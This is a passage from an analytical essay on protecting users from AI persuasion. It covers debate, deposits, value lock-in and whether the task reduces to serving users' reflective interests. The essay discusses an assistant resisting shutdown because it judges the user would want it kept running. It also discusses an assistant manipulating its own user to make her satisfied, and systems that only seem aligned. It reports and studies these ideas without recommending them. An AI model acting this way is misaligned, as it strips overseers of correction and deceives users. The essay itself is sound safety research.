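The two sides also need to be about equally skilled. Suppose being right gives the honest side odds of 3 to 1 with a given judge, so it wins 75 percent of debates between equals. If the dishonest side is skilled enough to cut those odds by a factor of three, the judge does no better than a coin flip, and if it can cut them by a factor of nine, the honest side wins only 25 percent of the time. Developers can ensure equal skill in training by using two copies of the same model, but a user can't, because the attacker chooses its own advocate.

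Experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging when the question has a known answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors had language models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the truth. In 2025, Salman Rahman and co-authors tested debate on contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already had strong views. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged the claims 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately than people who talked to a single adviser.

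These results suggest that a debate would help in case A and with the factual parts of case B, but they are less informative about how to weigh those facts. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) starts from models in which people who see the same evidence can rationally move further apart because they make different background assumptions about what it means. In the paper's own model, people disagree less once they share more of those assumptions, and data from 3,051 debates between people on r/ChangeMyView fit this pattern. Two neighbours could therefore watch the same excellent debate about the housing tax and disagree more afterwards, without either having made a mistake.

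Dai sees the same problem in philosophy, where people who have read the same literature can reach very different conclusions. In case C, the outcome of a debate would depend heavily on the user's assumptions, which the correspondent has had months to influence. Dai also worries that AI systems might extend the tree of arguments far beyond what anyone has time to read. Many people would then be tempted to let the systems draw the conclusions for them.

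### Reading less

An assistant doesn't have to answer arguments that its user never reads. Christiano expects that in a world full of AI persuaders, he would ignore messages from strangers, because nobody with a public email address could look at everything they received. He thinks this is already roughly true.

Ignoring strangers would stop most campaign bots in case B, but it would also stop a stranger who has found out that the user's candidate took bribes. It wouldn't stop attacks that arrive through people she trusts. If she reads messages from only twenty people, and an attacker has independently won over each of them with a probability of 5 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass on the attacker's views. Complete isolation would prevent this, but it would also cut her off from all twenty.

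Christiano considers the drawbacks of isolation in an essay on the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that whatever an unaligned AI system could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous, gain a similar amount of influence, and decide later what to use it for. If the assumption is true, people who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should expect to end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, two of which are about persuasion.

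Christiano calls one of these "persuasion as fragility". If an AI system pursues whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what she wants, without hacking the system or harming her. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness, since its goal doesn't depend on what any person thinks. People could protect themselves by talking to each other only in extremely controlled environments, but Christiano doubts that they would accept this. He expects them to be relatively happy to keep a physical distance from anything frightening, but to find losing contact with other people much harder.

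His less demanding suggestion is that assistants shouldn't treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. They would get new moral ideas from carefully chosen material instead. This wouldn't restrict the conversations, so the user in case C could keep writing to her correspondent. If she came to believe from the letters that she owes strangers nothing, the assistant would still manage her donations by the values it had learned before the letters began.

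This would limit the damage, but the assistant would have to separate facts from values, and many messages contain both. "Fish feel pain" is a factual claim that could change what she thinks is right. If the assistant accepts such claims from untrusted senders, the correspondent can change the assistant's picture of her values by choosing which facts to send, but if it rejects them, it will miss a lot of real information.

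Somebody also has to choose the trusted material. To do that well, they need to know what makes a moral argument trustworthy, which is about as hard as knowing what makes one manipulative. The user could pick sources she already agrees with, but those are unlikely to show her where she is wrong. And if the letters were right, her assistant will ignore an important moral insight she gained from them.

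### When some values spread more easily

The other failure on Christiano's list is "asymmetric persuasion", which he considers more important because it matters even before AI systems become powerful. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of complex and subtle values. The ideology's supporters can then gain influence through persuasion in a way that people with subtler values can't, even with equally good AI systems. Carlsmith also lists this among the ways good values might lose out, even if everyone's AI system does what its owner wants.

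An ideology with only a small advantage in persuasion can eventually win over almost everyone. Suppose it wins slightly more converts than it loses, so that the ratio of its supporters to everyone else grows by 10 percent a year. If it starts with 1 percent of the population, it reaches half in about 48 years and 99 percent in about 96. If everyone had half as many conversations, this would take roughly twice as long. Reading less therefore delays this kind of persuasion but doesn't change the outcome.

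Good values could also have the advantage, since careful readers may find them easier to accept than bad ones. Carlsmith admits that the argument is a little unfair, because it lets him pick whichever rival would have an advantage over good values.

Christiano has mixed feelings about asymmetric persuasion. To the extent that his own views came from kinds of argument he doesn't endorse, he is more inclined to sympathize with future people who have changed their minds in similar ways. But if a brute-force search could find an argument that convinced someone to maximize the complexity of the future, he wouldn't conclude that their decision was probably fine. He seems to judge a change of mind at least partly by how someone found the argument, much as Klenk's definition of manipulation depends on how the sender chose the message.

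### Waiting until the danger has passed

Christiano would prefer that people not settle hard moral questions under these conditions. In his story about AI, the dangerous period lasts very little calendar time. People would spend it surviving and keeping control of their resources, and leave most moral deliberation until technology is no longer changing so fast. A new moral theory can do less harm if nobody acts on it before then.

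Individual users could try a modest version of this now. In the contests with expert humans, most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI had faded within five to ten months. If changes in moral opinion fade like changes in political opinion, a user who told her assistant to delay any large donation by ten months would escape most of the effect of one conversation, and the assistant wouldn't have to judge the conversation. But the effect of honest arguments would probably fade too, and the correspondent in case C could renew the effect by writing again a week later.

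Christiano worries more about whether people would comply with the larger plan than about whether communities could recover their trust in each other afterwards. There are good reasons to expect poor compliance. People can't easily vote on a housing tax without thinking about who deserves help. Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, and someone who announces that she will form no new moral opinions for ten years is unlikely to gain status. Some moral questions can't wait. Dai expects faster technological progress to create many urgent philosophical problems about how to use new technologies safely and well. For example, people would have to decide during the dangerous period how much risk to accept in return for curing diseases sooner.

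If only some people wait, they protect their own values but leave public debate to everyone else. Parliaments will keep passing laws, and attackers will have more influence over those laws if the most cautious citizens have stopped taking part.

Dai argues for pausing AI development as soon as possible, perhaps with more pauses later, and using the time to work out how to make AI competent at philosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people probably won't be able to reduce all the AI risks other than takeover to an acceptable level. One reader replied that even a consensus in favour of a pause would produce at most a "speed bump". Dai's plan needs the cooperation of far fewer people than Christiano's, since most people don't develop AI, but it requires much more of those who do.

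Under Christiano's plan, somebody also has to decide when moral deliberation can safely resume. A sensible time would be when people can distinguish sincere arguments from attacks, but to know they had that ability, they would already need to have solved most of the original problem.

### Making senders pay

Deposits and legal liability let people read a message first and deal with any harm later. Christiano expects that anyone who wants his attention would normally put up a deposit, accept liability, or both, and lose money if they did something he would judge harmful on reflection. His assistant could then miss an attack when it happened and still report it afterwards. Even if any particular attack is unlikely to be caught, attackers lose resources on average. Reputation systems could also warn other people about the sender.

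Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s and earns the attacker G when it does. A judge later recognizes the attack with probability q and takes the attacker's deposit D. The attack then loses money on average if

qD > sG

In case A, suppose the adviser's owner earns an extra £300 whenever a user picks the high-fee fund, the adviser succeeds half the time, and the judge recognizes 30 percent of attacks. A deposit of more than £500 would make the attack unprofitable.

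Honest senders have to pay the same deposit, and the judge will sometimes condemn them by mistake. If this happens to 5 percent of honest advisers, each loses £25 on average. More generally, if f is the probability that the judge condemns an honest sender, a deposit just large enough to deter attackers costs honest senders an average of

(f / q) × sG

So the price of this defence depends on how well the judge can distinguish honest senders from attackers. In case A, the judge can look up the fees, and the price is a sixth of the attacker's expected gain. In case C, a judge who can't tell the correspondent's letters from a friend's will condemn both equally often, so f equals q. A friend who wants to write about ethics must then accept an average loss equal to the attacker's expected gain. A wealthy religious movement could afford this more easily than the friend.

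A court has advantages over the defending assistant. It can take months over a case and compare thousands of conversations with the same sender. It can also order a company to hand over its discarded drafts and the instructions it gave its AI system. With this evidence, a court could apply definitions of manipulation that depend on how the sender chose the message, which the assistant usually can't do.

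Random audits would make such thorough investigations affordable. If a court examined one conversation in a hundred and always recognized an attack when it looked, a deposit of just over £15,000 would deter the fund adviser. A company could pay that, but very few friends could. Deposits also work against anonymous or foreign senders, whom a court might never find, because these senders have to pay before their message arrives.

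But the court must still decide what counts as harm. It can calculate the user's lost returns in the case of the fund, but for the housing tax it would have to decide whether a changed vote is a loss, and to whom. In case C, the user may be the correspondent's best witness, because she is grateful for the letters and wants the deposit returned. Christiano's standard is what she would judge on reflection, but the court can't observe that any better than her assistant can. The court could rely on a statement she wrote before the first letter, but under that rule an abolitionist would have to pay for converting a slave owner.

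An attacker that can persuade the user may also be able to persuade judges, or the legislators who write the definition of harm. Reputation systems don't need a court, but if readers supply the scores, a sender who pleases them will get a better reputation than one who tells them something useful but unwelcome.

### Value lock-in

All these defences can protect the user more strongly by making it harder for anything to change her mind. Her beliefs stay the same if a reply cancels every argument, if the wait never ends, or if no sender can afford the deposit. At the extreme, the result is value lock-in, where all her present beliefs become permanent, including the mistaken ones.

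In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that trying to lock in today's best guesses about a good future for civilization risks making errors permanent before we can see them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition between value systems, but he worries that imposing them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

Dai fears that people will choose to lock in their own values. In a volatile and unpredictable world, they may ask their AI systems to protect them from value drift, meaning unwanted changes in their values, even though they can't effectively distinguish it from philosophical progress. Shah, who considers AI persuasion a much smaller risk than Dai does, expects people to use AI to gain status by showing loyalty to a cause. But he doesn't expect most of them to fix their values so firmly that they can't change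 their minds, because groups change which causes they reward. Some groups moved from atheism to anti-racism, for example, and anyone who had locked in the old cause would then have lost status.

Dai replied that most people don't think that far ahead. They would see others in their group win admiration for locking in their values and copy them to avoid falling behind. This could happen suddenly or in small steps, like past "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to be the strictest. Shah seems right that permanent loyalty is a poor long-term strategy for gaining status, but people who follow Dai's pattern would discover this only after giving up the ability to change course.

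As Dai pointed out in the original post, people who consider their values simple and settled lose little from lock-in. People who are morally uncertain lose much more, because they need other people's arguments to find out whether they are wrong.

To see how the choice depends on doubt, let u be the probability that the user gives to her present values being mistaken. Suppose that if they are mistaken and she keeps listening to people, she has a 50 percent chance of finding out. If they are right, she has a 10 percent chance of losing them to an attacker. If she considers both outcomes equally important, blocking all influence is the better choice when

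0.1 × (1 − u) > 0.5 × u

which is true if u is below about 17 percent. Someone who gives a 2 percent probability to being wrong should block everything, while someone at 30 percent should keep listening and accept the risk of attack. If attackers improve until they have a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Better attackers would therefore give even people with serious doubts a reason to stop listening.

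People who block incoming arguments can still send their own. A movement whose members have no doubts could run AI persuaders against everyone else and never have to consider a reply. Over time, this would favour values whose holders were certain from the start, whether or not those values were good. Dai also expects people who are less cautious, or who think a formula can express their values, to hand those values over to AI systems first and gain an advantage that might force others to follow. Shah agreed that this was plausible. Carlsmith mentions that people who don't mind if values drift also have an advantage, because they put no effort into preventing it. But this does little to help a user who wants to keep what is good in her values and correct the rest.

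She might compromise by telling her assistant to block moral arguments from strangers for one year at a time. But each time she decides whether to renew the block, she will have spent the past year hearing very little that could change her mind.

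## Whether the task reduces to serving the user's real interests

A user who blocks moral arguments for a year at a time has to decide at each renewal which arguments would do her good. Her assistant could advise her much better if it knew her preferences on reflection, meaning what she would want after idealized deliberation. So perhaps an assistant that served its user's real interests would already protect her from manipulation, and this protection isn't a separate task.

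The argument for this has three premises:

1. To protect a user from manipulation, the assistant must distinguish good influence from bad.
2. In hard cases, whether an influence is good depends on what the user would endorse on reflection.
3. An assistant can only make a distinction reliably if it can track whatever the distinction depends on.

So an assistant that can protect its user in hard cases already tracks what she would endorse on reflection, which is what "real interests" means here.

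An optimist could conclude from this that nobody needs to work on manipulation, because an AI system that serves its user will handle it, while a pessimist could conclude that nobody can solve manipulation before solving the hardest part of alignment. Rohin Shah was fairly optimistic in an exchange with Dai in late 2018. Shah argued that if a technical safeguard does what the operator would want on reflection, a well-motivated AI system would do the same without it. If the safeguard goes against what the operator would want, it is hard to see how the system would learn what to do, or why the operator would use it.

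### Testing the premises

An assistant can reduce the harm from manipulation without distinguishing good influence from bad. Delays and deposits do this, but they weaken good influence too. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, describes a similar stopgap by Max Harms, which penalizes an AI system for any difference between a person's values and what they would be if the system did nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage the system from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes adds that even plain facts can change what a person wants, though he later said he may have overstated this. The assistant therefore needs to distinguish good influence from bad only if the user wants to keep the good, as most users presumably do.

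Byrnes also gives a reason to think that hard cases depend on the user's verdict. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people feel that Bob's will, not yours, caused the press. Byrnes thinks our idea of manipulation rests on this picture of a free will with no earlier causes, which he considers scientifically wrong. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. If he is right, we shouldn't expect any property of the letters in case C to settle whether they are manipulative, and the user's considered verdict is a natural substitute.

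"What the user would reject on reflection" may only be a substitute for a definition of manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of a book from Cambridge University Press, shares Ackerman and Cohen's suspicion that no definition captures manipulation. If so, this one doesn't either. Byrnes wonders whether the standard defines manipulation or just gives the AI system a different goal. If it gives a different goal, the user would be getting a different service from the one she asked for, though she may not mind if she cares more about her interests than about the word "manipulation".

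One reader of Byrnes's essay was more hopeful about finding a definition. The reader argued that a general intelligence probably solves large problems by handing parts of them to subsystems. It wouldn't be very intelligent if those subsystems kept manipulating each other's goals, so any capable system must contain some workable form of non-manipulation. The reader conceded that this doesn't show what that form is. Byrnes replied that human thought doesn't seem to consist of separate modules in this way.

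"Endorse" is also ambiguous. The user might endorse a conclusion but object to how someone led her to it, as Tonya might if she learned how Irving had kept her away from her abusive partner. If only the method matters, the assistant needs to know much less about her. It might be enough to know that she doesn't want anyone to choose letters for their effect on her, which she could tell it today. Focusing on the method is probably the best way to resist the reduction, but she would presumably want exceptions, such as an excellent argument that an optimizer happened to pick. To recognize those, the assistant has to know what the argument is worth to her.

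The assistant must track far more of her real interests in some cases than in others. In case A, it needs to know how she feels about returns, fees and risk, which it could probably learn from a short questionnaire. In case B, it needs to know which effects of the housing tax she cares about. In case C, the letters are about her most general values, so nearly all of her interests are relevant. The reduction therefore holds for case C, part of case B and very little of case A.

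Even in case C, the reduction only works in one direction. An assistant could know exactly what its user would want on reflection and still miss an attack, because the attacker predicts her reactions better than the assistant does. Shah made a similar point in 2018. He was less optimistic about defending people's values than about helping people understand their values, because defence probably requires a very competent system and leaves it no time to become more competent.

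### How much "what the user wants" includes

An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what its user wants. Whether it would defend her beliefs against persuasion depends on what counts as something she wants. Christiano and Dai argued about this at length in the discussion under Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

Christiano said he meant short-term preferences on reflection. They are short-term because they concern things like staying in control, being well informed and gaining resources to use later. They have to be preferences on reflection because a user who wants control wants to actually be in control, not just feel that she is, and she often can't tell whether she is.

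This handles much of case C. After six months of letters, the user may feel well informed. An assistant that served her wish to actually be well informed would still tell her, if it knew, that the correspondent discards most of its drafts. It would not need a view on what she owes to strangers to do that. It could also keep her options open and ask her about the harder questions later, which Christiano calls a natural strategy for getting a user what she wants.

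Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense to argue that his systems would be safe and in a broad sense to argue that they would be competitive. In earlier writing, Christiano had described systems with very narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such a system is relatively safe because it never pursues goals wildly different from the user's own, but it couldn't keep up with an AI system that plans years ahead, or protect anyone from one. A system that tries to "acquire flexible influence" for its user might keep up, but it has to judge what will be good for her in the long run.

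Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only for one step in training, and that the system people finally use would learn from an even smarter one. He also conceded that he had once written "narrow" where he meant "short-term". Dai said this cleared up a lot.

Another participant, Issa Rice, listed six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long". Two of them explain most of the confusion: how far into the future the preference extends and how much thinking lies behind it. "I want to read tomorrow's letter" concerns only the next day, but the user might have to think for years to find out whether she would endorse it. What a user would want in the short term after reflection can therefore be as hard to discover as a plan for a whole life.

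The researcher Abram Demski worried that a system that served only short-term preferences would feed people candy, since they like the taste and avoid it only for their health. Christiano replied that he would rank near-term outcomes by their consequences, including distant ones. This answers the candy objection, but it means the system has to consider the long term again. Whether the user should want tomorrow's letter depends on how the letters will change her over time, and on whether she would be glad of the result. Her wish to be well informed justifies telling her about the discarded drafts, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do about a letter that is correct and that the correspondent also selected for its effect.

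### When the user disagrees with her reflective self

Rice pointed out that people and their reflective selves would disagree about many things, since otherwise there would be no point in reflecting. An assistant that acts for the reflective self will therefore often annoy the actual user. Suppose the user in case C tells her assistant to stop commenting on the letters, but it concludes that on reflection she would want the comments. It has to either disobey her or act against its best estimate of what she really wants.

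Dai noticed that this could apply to switching the assistant off. AI safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. An assistant that served the user's preferences on reflection might resist being shut down if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that an assistant could serve those preferences without being corrigible, and said developers may want to enforce corrigibility as a safeguard. Otherwise, he would expect a well-calibrated system that understood people reasonably well to be right on average when it chose not to be corrigible.

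An assistant's average accuracy is less reassuring when an attacker picks the cases. Suppose the assistant overrides its user only when it is 95 percent sure, and is right in 95 of every 100 ordinary cases. An attacker can look for situations like the five the assistant gets wrong. For example, the attacker could imitate the style of letters from the user's sister until the assistant blocks the real ones against the user's instructions.

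Dai thinks respecting a user's decisions is generally in tension with protecting her from an opponent who exploits her mistakes. He compares it to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may see that your opponent is getting into better positions, but all you can do about it is let your own AI choose all your moves.

A deeper problem is that the user may not know her own values, and asking her about them isn't safe. In 2018, Dai asked Shah to think of a human as a badly designed AI system that has passed tests on only a very narrow range of inputs. Nobody understands its code, it has many security holes, and it has only a confused idea of its own goals. A much more powerful system shouldn't ask such a person arbitrary questions. It would have to break each question into smaller ones that she could safely handle, and then infer her answer to the original question. Shah replied that AI systems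 could take on new tasks gradually, and that people could deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact.

The assistant also has to work out how its user would reflect. Dai noted that it might correctly learn that she wants to stay in control, but wrongly conclude that on reflection she would not, because it misunderstands her mind or extends her reasoning in a way she wouldn't accept. Christiano agreed that the system still needs to be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has clearly defined the right thing, and that this seems like the main way to fail. This is a large concession because it means intent alignment contains a problem that nobody has specified. He also allowed that a person might become selfish on reflection and turn against what she values now. He still considers idealized reflection the best standard available, because people could incorporate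 anything better into the process.

### The circle

The assistant learns about the user's real interests mostly from what she says and does, which the attacker is trying to change. In case C, the assistant needs an estimate of her considered values to judge the letters, but after a few months the estimate depends partly on the letters.

Suppose the assistant asks her every month how much she owes to strangers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averages all her answers. She answered 70 each time in the two years before the letters, and under their influence she answers 30. The assistant's estimate falls to 62 after six months of letters and to 50 after two years. If it averaged only the last six answers, its estimate would reach 30 within six months. Averaging more answers protects her from the correspondent for longer, but it makes the assistant just as slow to accept a change of mind that she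 reached by careful thought. The answers look the same in both cases, so the assistant can't solve the problem by changing how many it averages.

An assistant as capable as the attacker can correct for the letters, because it knows how they affect her answers. But to do so it must estimate what she would have said without them, so every way out of the circularity depends on some version of the user that the attacker hasn't influenced.

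The simplest version uses her past self as the standard. The assistant could save what she wrote before the attack and judge the letters by that. This works well in case A, where she can write down her goals before she meets the adviser. It is harder in case C, because the start of the attack may be unknown, and old records contain little about questions she had never considered. Her old opinions also came partly from advertising, propaganda and the people she happened to meet. If the assistant never updates the records, the result is value lock-in.

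Another option is for the AI system to answer to a sheltered copy of the user. Christiano mentioned "a hypothetical version of the user who is more secure", but said he had no strong view on whether a system should answer to that person or to the actual user. Dai replied that he had little idea what answering to such a person would mean. The system would have to imagine her safe from attack, with enough time to think and probably some company, and whoever chose those conditions would influence her conclusions. Byrnes asks whether a person with unlimited time to reflect would go mad, what to do if so, and what share of people would reach true beliefs even in ideal conditions.

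*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, offers the most developed way out of this problem. It is mainly about getting AI systems to say honestly what they know, such as whether the people on a camera feed are really alive. Its methods probably can't reveal subtle manipulation, because they don't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that people don't understand. The report therefore relies on manipulation being rare by default and happening only when someone selects their actions very carefully.

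In its example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to make people value paperclips. Five years later, they decide to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in their reasoning looks wrong. But they could have watched many other advertisements instead, and beforehand they had no strong preference among them. If the assistant predicts what they would conclude after each one, it will find that nearly all versions of this person consider paperclips a waste of time. It can then side with the majority without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that manipulation had occurred.

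This avoids the circularity, since the attacker has reached only one of many versions of the user. But it also discounts any other rare influence. Suppose the assistant imagines a thousand futures that differ only in what the user reads this month, and she changes her mind about strangers in ten of them. The assistant would be right to side with the other 990 if the correspondent's most persuasive drafts changed her mind, but not if she did so after reading the one good argument she had never heard.

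*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a related failure. Suppose that people slowly go mad unless the air has a particular composition. An assistant that imagined a person in many kinds of air would find that most versions of the person go mad, and might mistake their madness for the result of good deliberation. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to familiar conditions. That seems sensible for air, but it is less helpful for new moral ideas, which are by definition unfamiliar.

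The method also requires the assistant to predict what would have happened if the attacker had acted differently. According to the report, this is plausible but far from certain, and may remain an open problem. Encounters with AI persuaders may also stop being rare. If most of what people read comes from AI persuaders, most of the imagined versions will have met one, and the majority view may be that of whoever runs the most persuaders.

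An assistant may also have an incentive to manipulate its own user, since making her satisfied can be easier than earning money for her in a competitive economy. The report proposes having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making a future's inhabitants easy to please doesn't raise its score. However, the judges' preferences may not match those of anyone who lives in the future they are judging.

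Finally, the user could choose her own successors. She picks the version of herself from tomorrow that she trusts most, that version picks the next, and the assistant acts on what the last one would approve of. Each version has to judge only a small step, such as whether someone has slept, eaten and talked to sensible people. But if each choice has a 0.1 percent chance of going seriously wrong, a chain of 1,000 has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding every serious mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this risk because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. That comparison is fair for a world without AI persuaders, but in case C the correspondent would be trying to influence every step.

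Byrnes also considers having AI systems simply learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and which are bad. He doubts this would be enough for the kind of AI he studies, which would learn somewhat like a human brain. If such a system also had another goal, it could gradually shift people's sense of what is acceptable while regarding its influence as helpful advice. He declines to say whether this applies to today's language models.

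### What partial specifications can do

Lawmakers and developers could set some rules before anyone resolves the circularity. They could require AI persuaders to make no false claims, to disclose who pays for them and what their goals are, and to report important facts they left out. Each requirement is a partial specification because it covers only some manipulation, but people can often check whether a system complies.

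Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) gives a good example of what disclosure could do. A nurse has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, her poor sleep and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers her extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the platform's chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has enough information about her to tailor a persuasive argument either way. Requiring it to tell her "your employer provides this service and saves money if you accept" does not take a theory of her real interests.

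The same article explains why existing rules don't do this. Governments require disclosure of who funds political advertisements but mostly don't regulate their content, and they often rely on journalists and public outcry to expose the worst. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so there may be no one else to see it and object. Disclosure rules for AI persuaders would therefore need audits as well.

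The experiments with truthful chatbots and disclosed instructions give these rules some support, although a good part of the persuasion remained in both.

How much harm the rules would prevent depends on how we weigh the cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 attacks, 700 are like case A, 250 like case B and 50 like case C, and that the rules stop 80, 40 and 5 percent of them respectively. The rules would stop about 660 attacks, or two thirds. But if each attack like case C does a hundred times as much harm as any of the others, they would prevent only about 15 percent of the total harm. So someone who worries about fraud and someone who worries about the future of human values could agree on all the facts and disagree about whether the rules are nearly sufficient.

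Partial specifications are also safer, which is easy to overlook if the task is reduced to serving the user's real interests. An assistant that tracks its user's deepest interests, and acts on them even when she disagrees, has great power over her. She has little protection if it is wrong or someone tampers with it. An assistant that only checks claims, names sponsors and lists omissions can do much less damage, although it still has to decide which omissions matter.

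The main objection is that attackers will move to whatever the rules allow. A fund company that can't hide its fees could pay for a friendly correspondent who writes about the good life and mentions the fund once a year. In the discussion under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one reader worried that progress on well-understood problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. Another replied that working on a partly understood problem is a good way to make it clearer. That seems plausible for disclosure, since researchers could learn far more about attacks like case C if persuaders had to log their discarded drafts.

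### Whether failure would be catastrophic

All this matters much less if AI manipulation is just another social problem. In an exchange from the early 2020s, Shah told Dai that misaligned AI was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem. (An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise.) Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. He asked whether, if the risk from misalignment was 10 percent, Shah's view implied a risk from persuasion of only 1 in 1,000, and Shah said this was about right. On the same assumption, Dai's ratio implies a risk of 2 to 10 percent.

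Shah called his figures "very fake numbers", but he gave reasons for them. He argued that several things must all happen for AI persuasion to ruin the future. People must choose to use AI for persuasion on a large scale instead of, say, retiring to live in luxury. AI must be better at persuading people than at defending them, or people must decline the defence. The result must also be bad enough to ruin the future. Shah thought he could come up with 10 to 300 other risks that sounded about as plausible, and they can't all be likely. He also argued that a society that let persuasion get so far out of hand would probably be bad at coordinating in general, so something else might have ruined its future anyway.

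Shah and Dai could reach such different estimates by making different assumptions about a few probabilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people use AI persuasion on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that attackers then beat defenders, a 4 percent chance that this ruins the future, and a 25 percent chance that solving persuasion alone would have saved it. Multiplying these gives Shah's 1 in 1,000. Changing them to 90, 50, 10 and 50 percent gives a little over 2 percent, which is within Dai's range. None of these changes is unreasonable, and nobody has good evidence for any of the numbers.

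The last factor comes from how Shah defined the risk. He counted only catastrophes that people would have avoided by solving persuasion while everything else stayed the same. This definition is good for deciding what to work on next. But suppose two problems would each ruin the future by themselves. Solving only one wouldn't save the future, so both get a risk of zero. This makes the definition less suitable for asking whether solving every problem that people can specify would be enough. In that scenario, most of the other problems are already solved, so solving persuasion is much more likely to prevent a catastrophe. Without the last factor, the first calculation gives 1 in 250.

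In 2018, Christiano put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within about 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20 percent of the value of the future. Together, these figures give an expected loss of roughly 0.3 percent a year. He thought work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment, but he considered the problem real and said the comparison depended entirely on such numbers.

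These estimates all predate the experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. The newer evidence makes it more likely that people will use AI for persuasion, since campaigns and companies already do. It is much weaker evidence about whether attackers will beat defenders who have good assistants, and almost no evidence about whether the result could ruin the future. The fading effects and the poor response to campaign texts are mildly reassuring about the near term.

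More recent warnings don't include comparable numbers. For example, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Elon Musk wrote in autumn 2026 that a highly persuasive superintelligence would suddenly defeat a very large number of people, perhaps including himself. Musk runs an AI company, so he may know something about this, but Okaz reports no evidence for the prediction.

### Whether it is enough to solve every specified problem

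Someone might reply that people can specify a user's real interests indirectly. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on the website Arbital, defines the value U of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

An assistant would then take the action with the highest expected value of U. This identifies the goal precisely, but it isn't a specification, because neither the user nor the developers could check whether an assistant that withheld a letter had followed the formula.

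Christiano thinks solving every specified problem isn't enough unless AI systems also try to do what their users want on reflection. If they do, he expects people to stay in control and settle the remaining questions later, without anyone having to specify the answers now. But he worries that some people won't care about the long-term future and might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

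Shah's position is closer to a yes, at least for avoiding catastrophe. In 2018, he expected people to deal with the leftover problems mostly through coordination, such as agreeing to deliberate for a long time before making any irreversible decisions. Dai asked why the same optimism wouldn't apply to coordinating to delay AI, which would remove the urgency of solving alignment. Shah thought that stopping a process already running is harder than setting rules for things people haven't started to do, but he wasn't confident in this view.

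He later conceded one case in which knowing people's values would prevent harm that intent alignment wouldn't. Suppose someone threatens to torture a vast number of simulated people unless the user hands over her resources. If she knew that preventing suffering isn't the only thing that matters, she might refuse, because she could use those resources to create enough happy lives to outweigh the suffering. If she isn't sure what matters, the threat is more likely to work. Shah agreed that such risks could be significant.

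Dai thinks the task doesn't reduce to serving the user's real interests, because even well-meaning AI systems may be poor at the kind of reasoning case C calls for, and nobody will notice. In one comment, he imagines systems that seem quite well aligned but can't reliably solve hard alignment problems, and only produce solutions that look good to people and to the systems themselves. A defending assistant with this flaw would write warnings about the correspondent's letters that seem sensible, and neither the assistant nor the user could identify the mistaken ones.

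He sees some hope that future AI advisers could explain the obscure problems to the people in charge, but that again depends on how good the advisers are at philosophy. One reader of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* doubted that developers could improve AI systems' philosophical ability faster than their other abilities. Philosophy depends on skills like precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion, the reader argued, which would also make an AI system better at almost everything else, presumably including persuasion.
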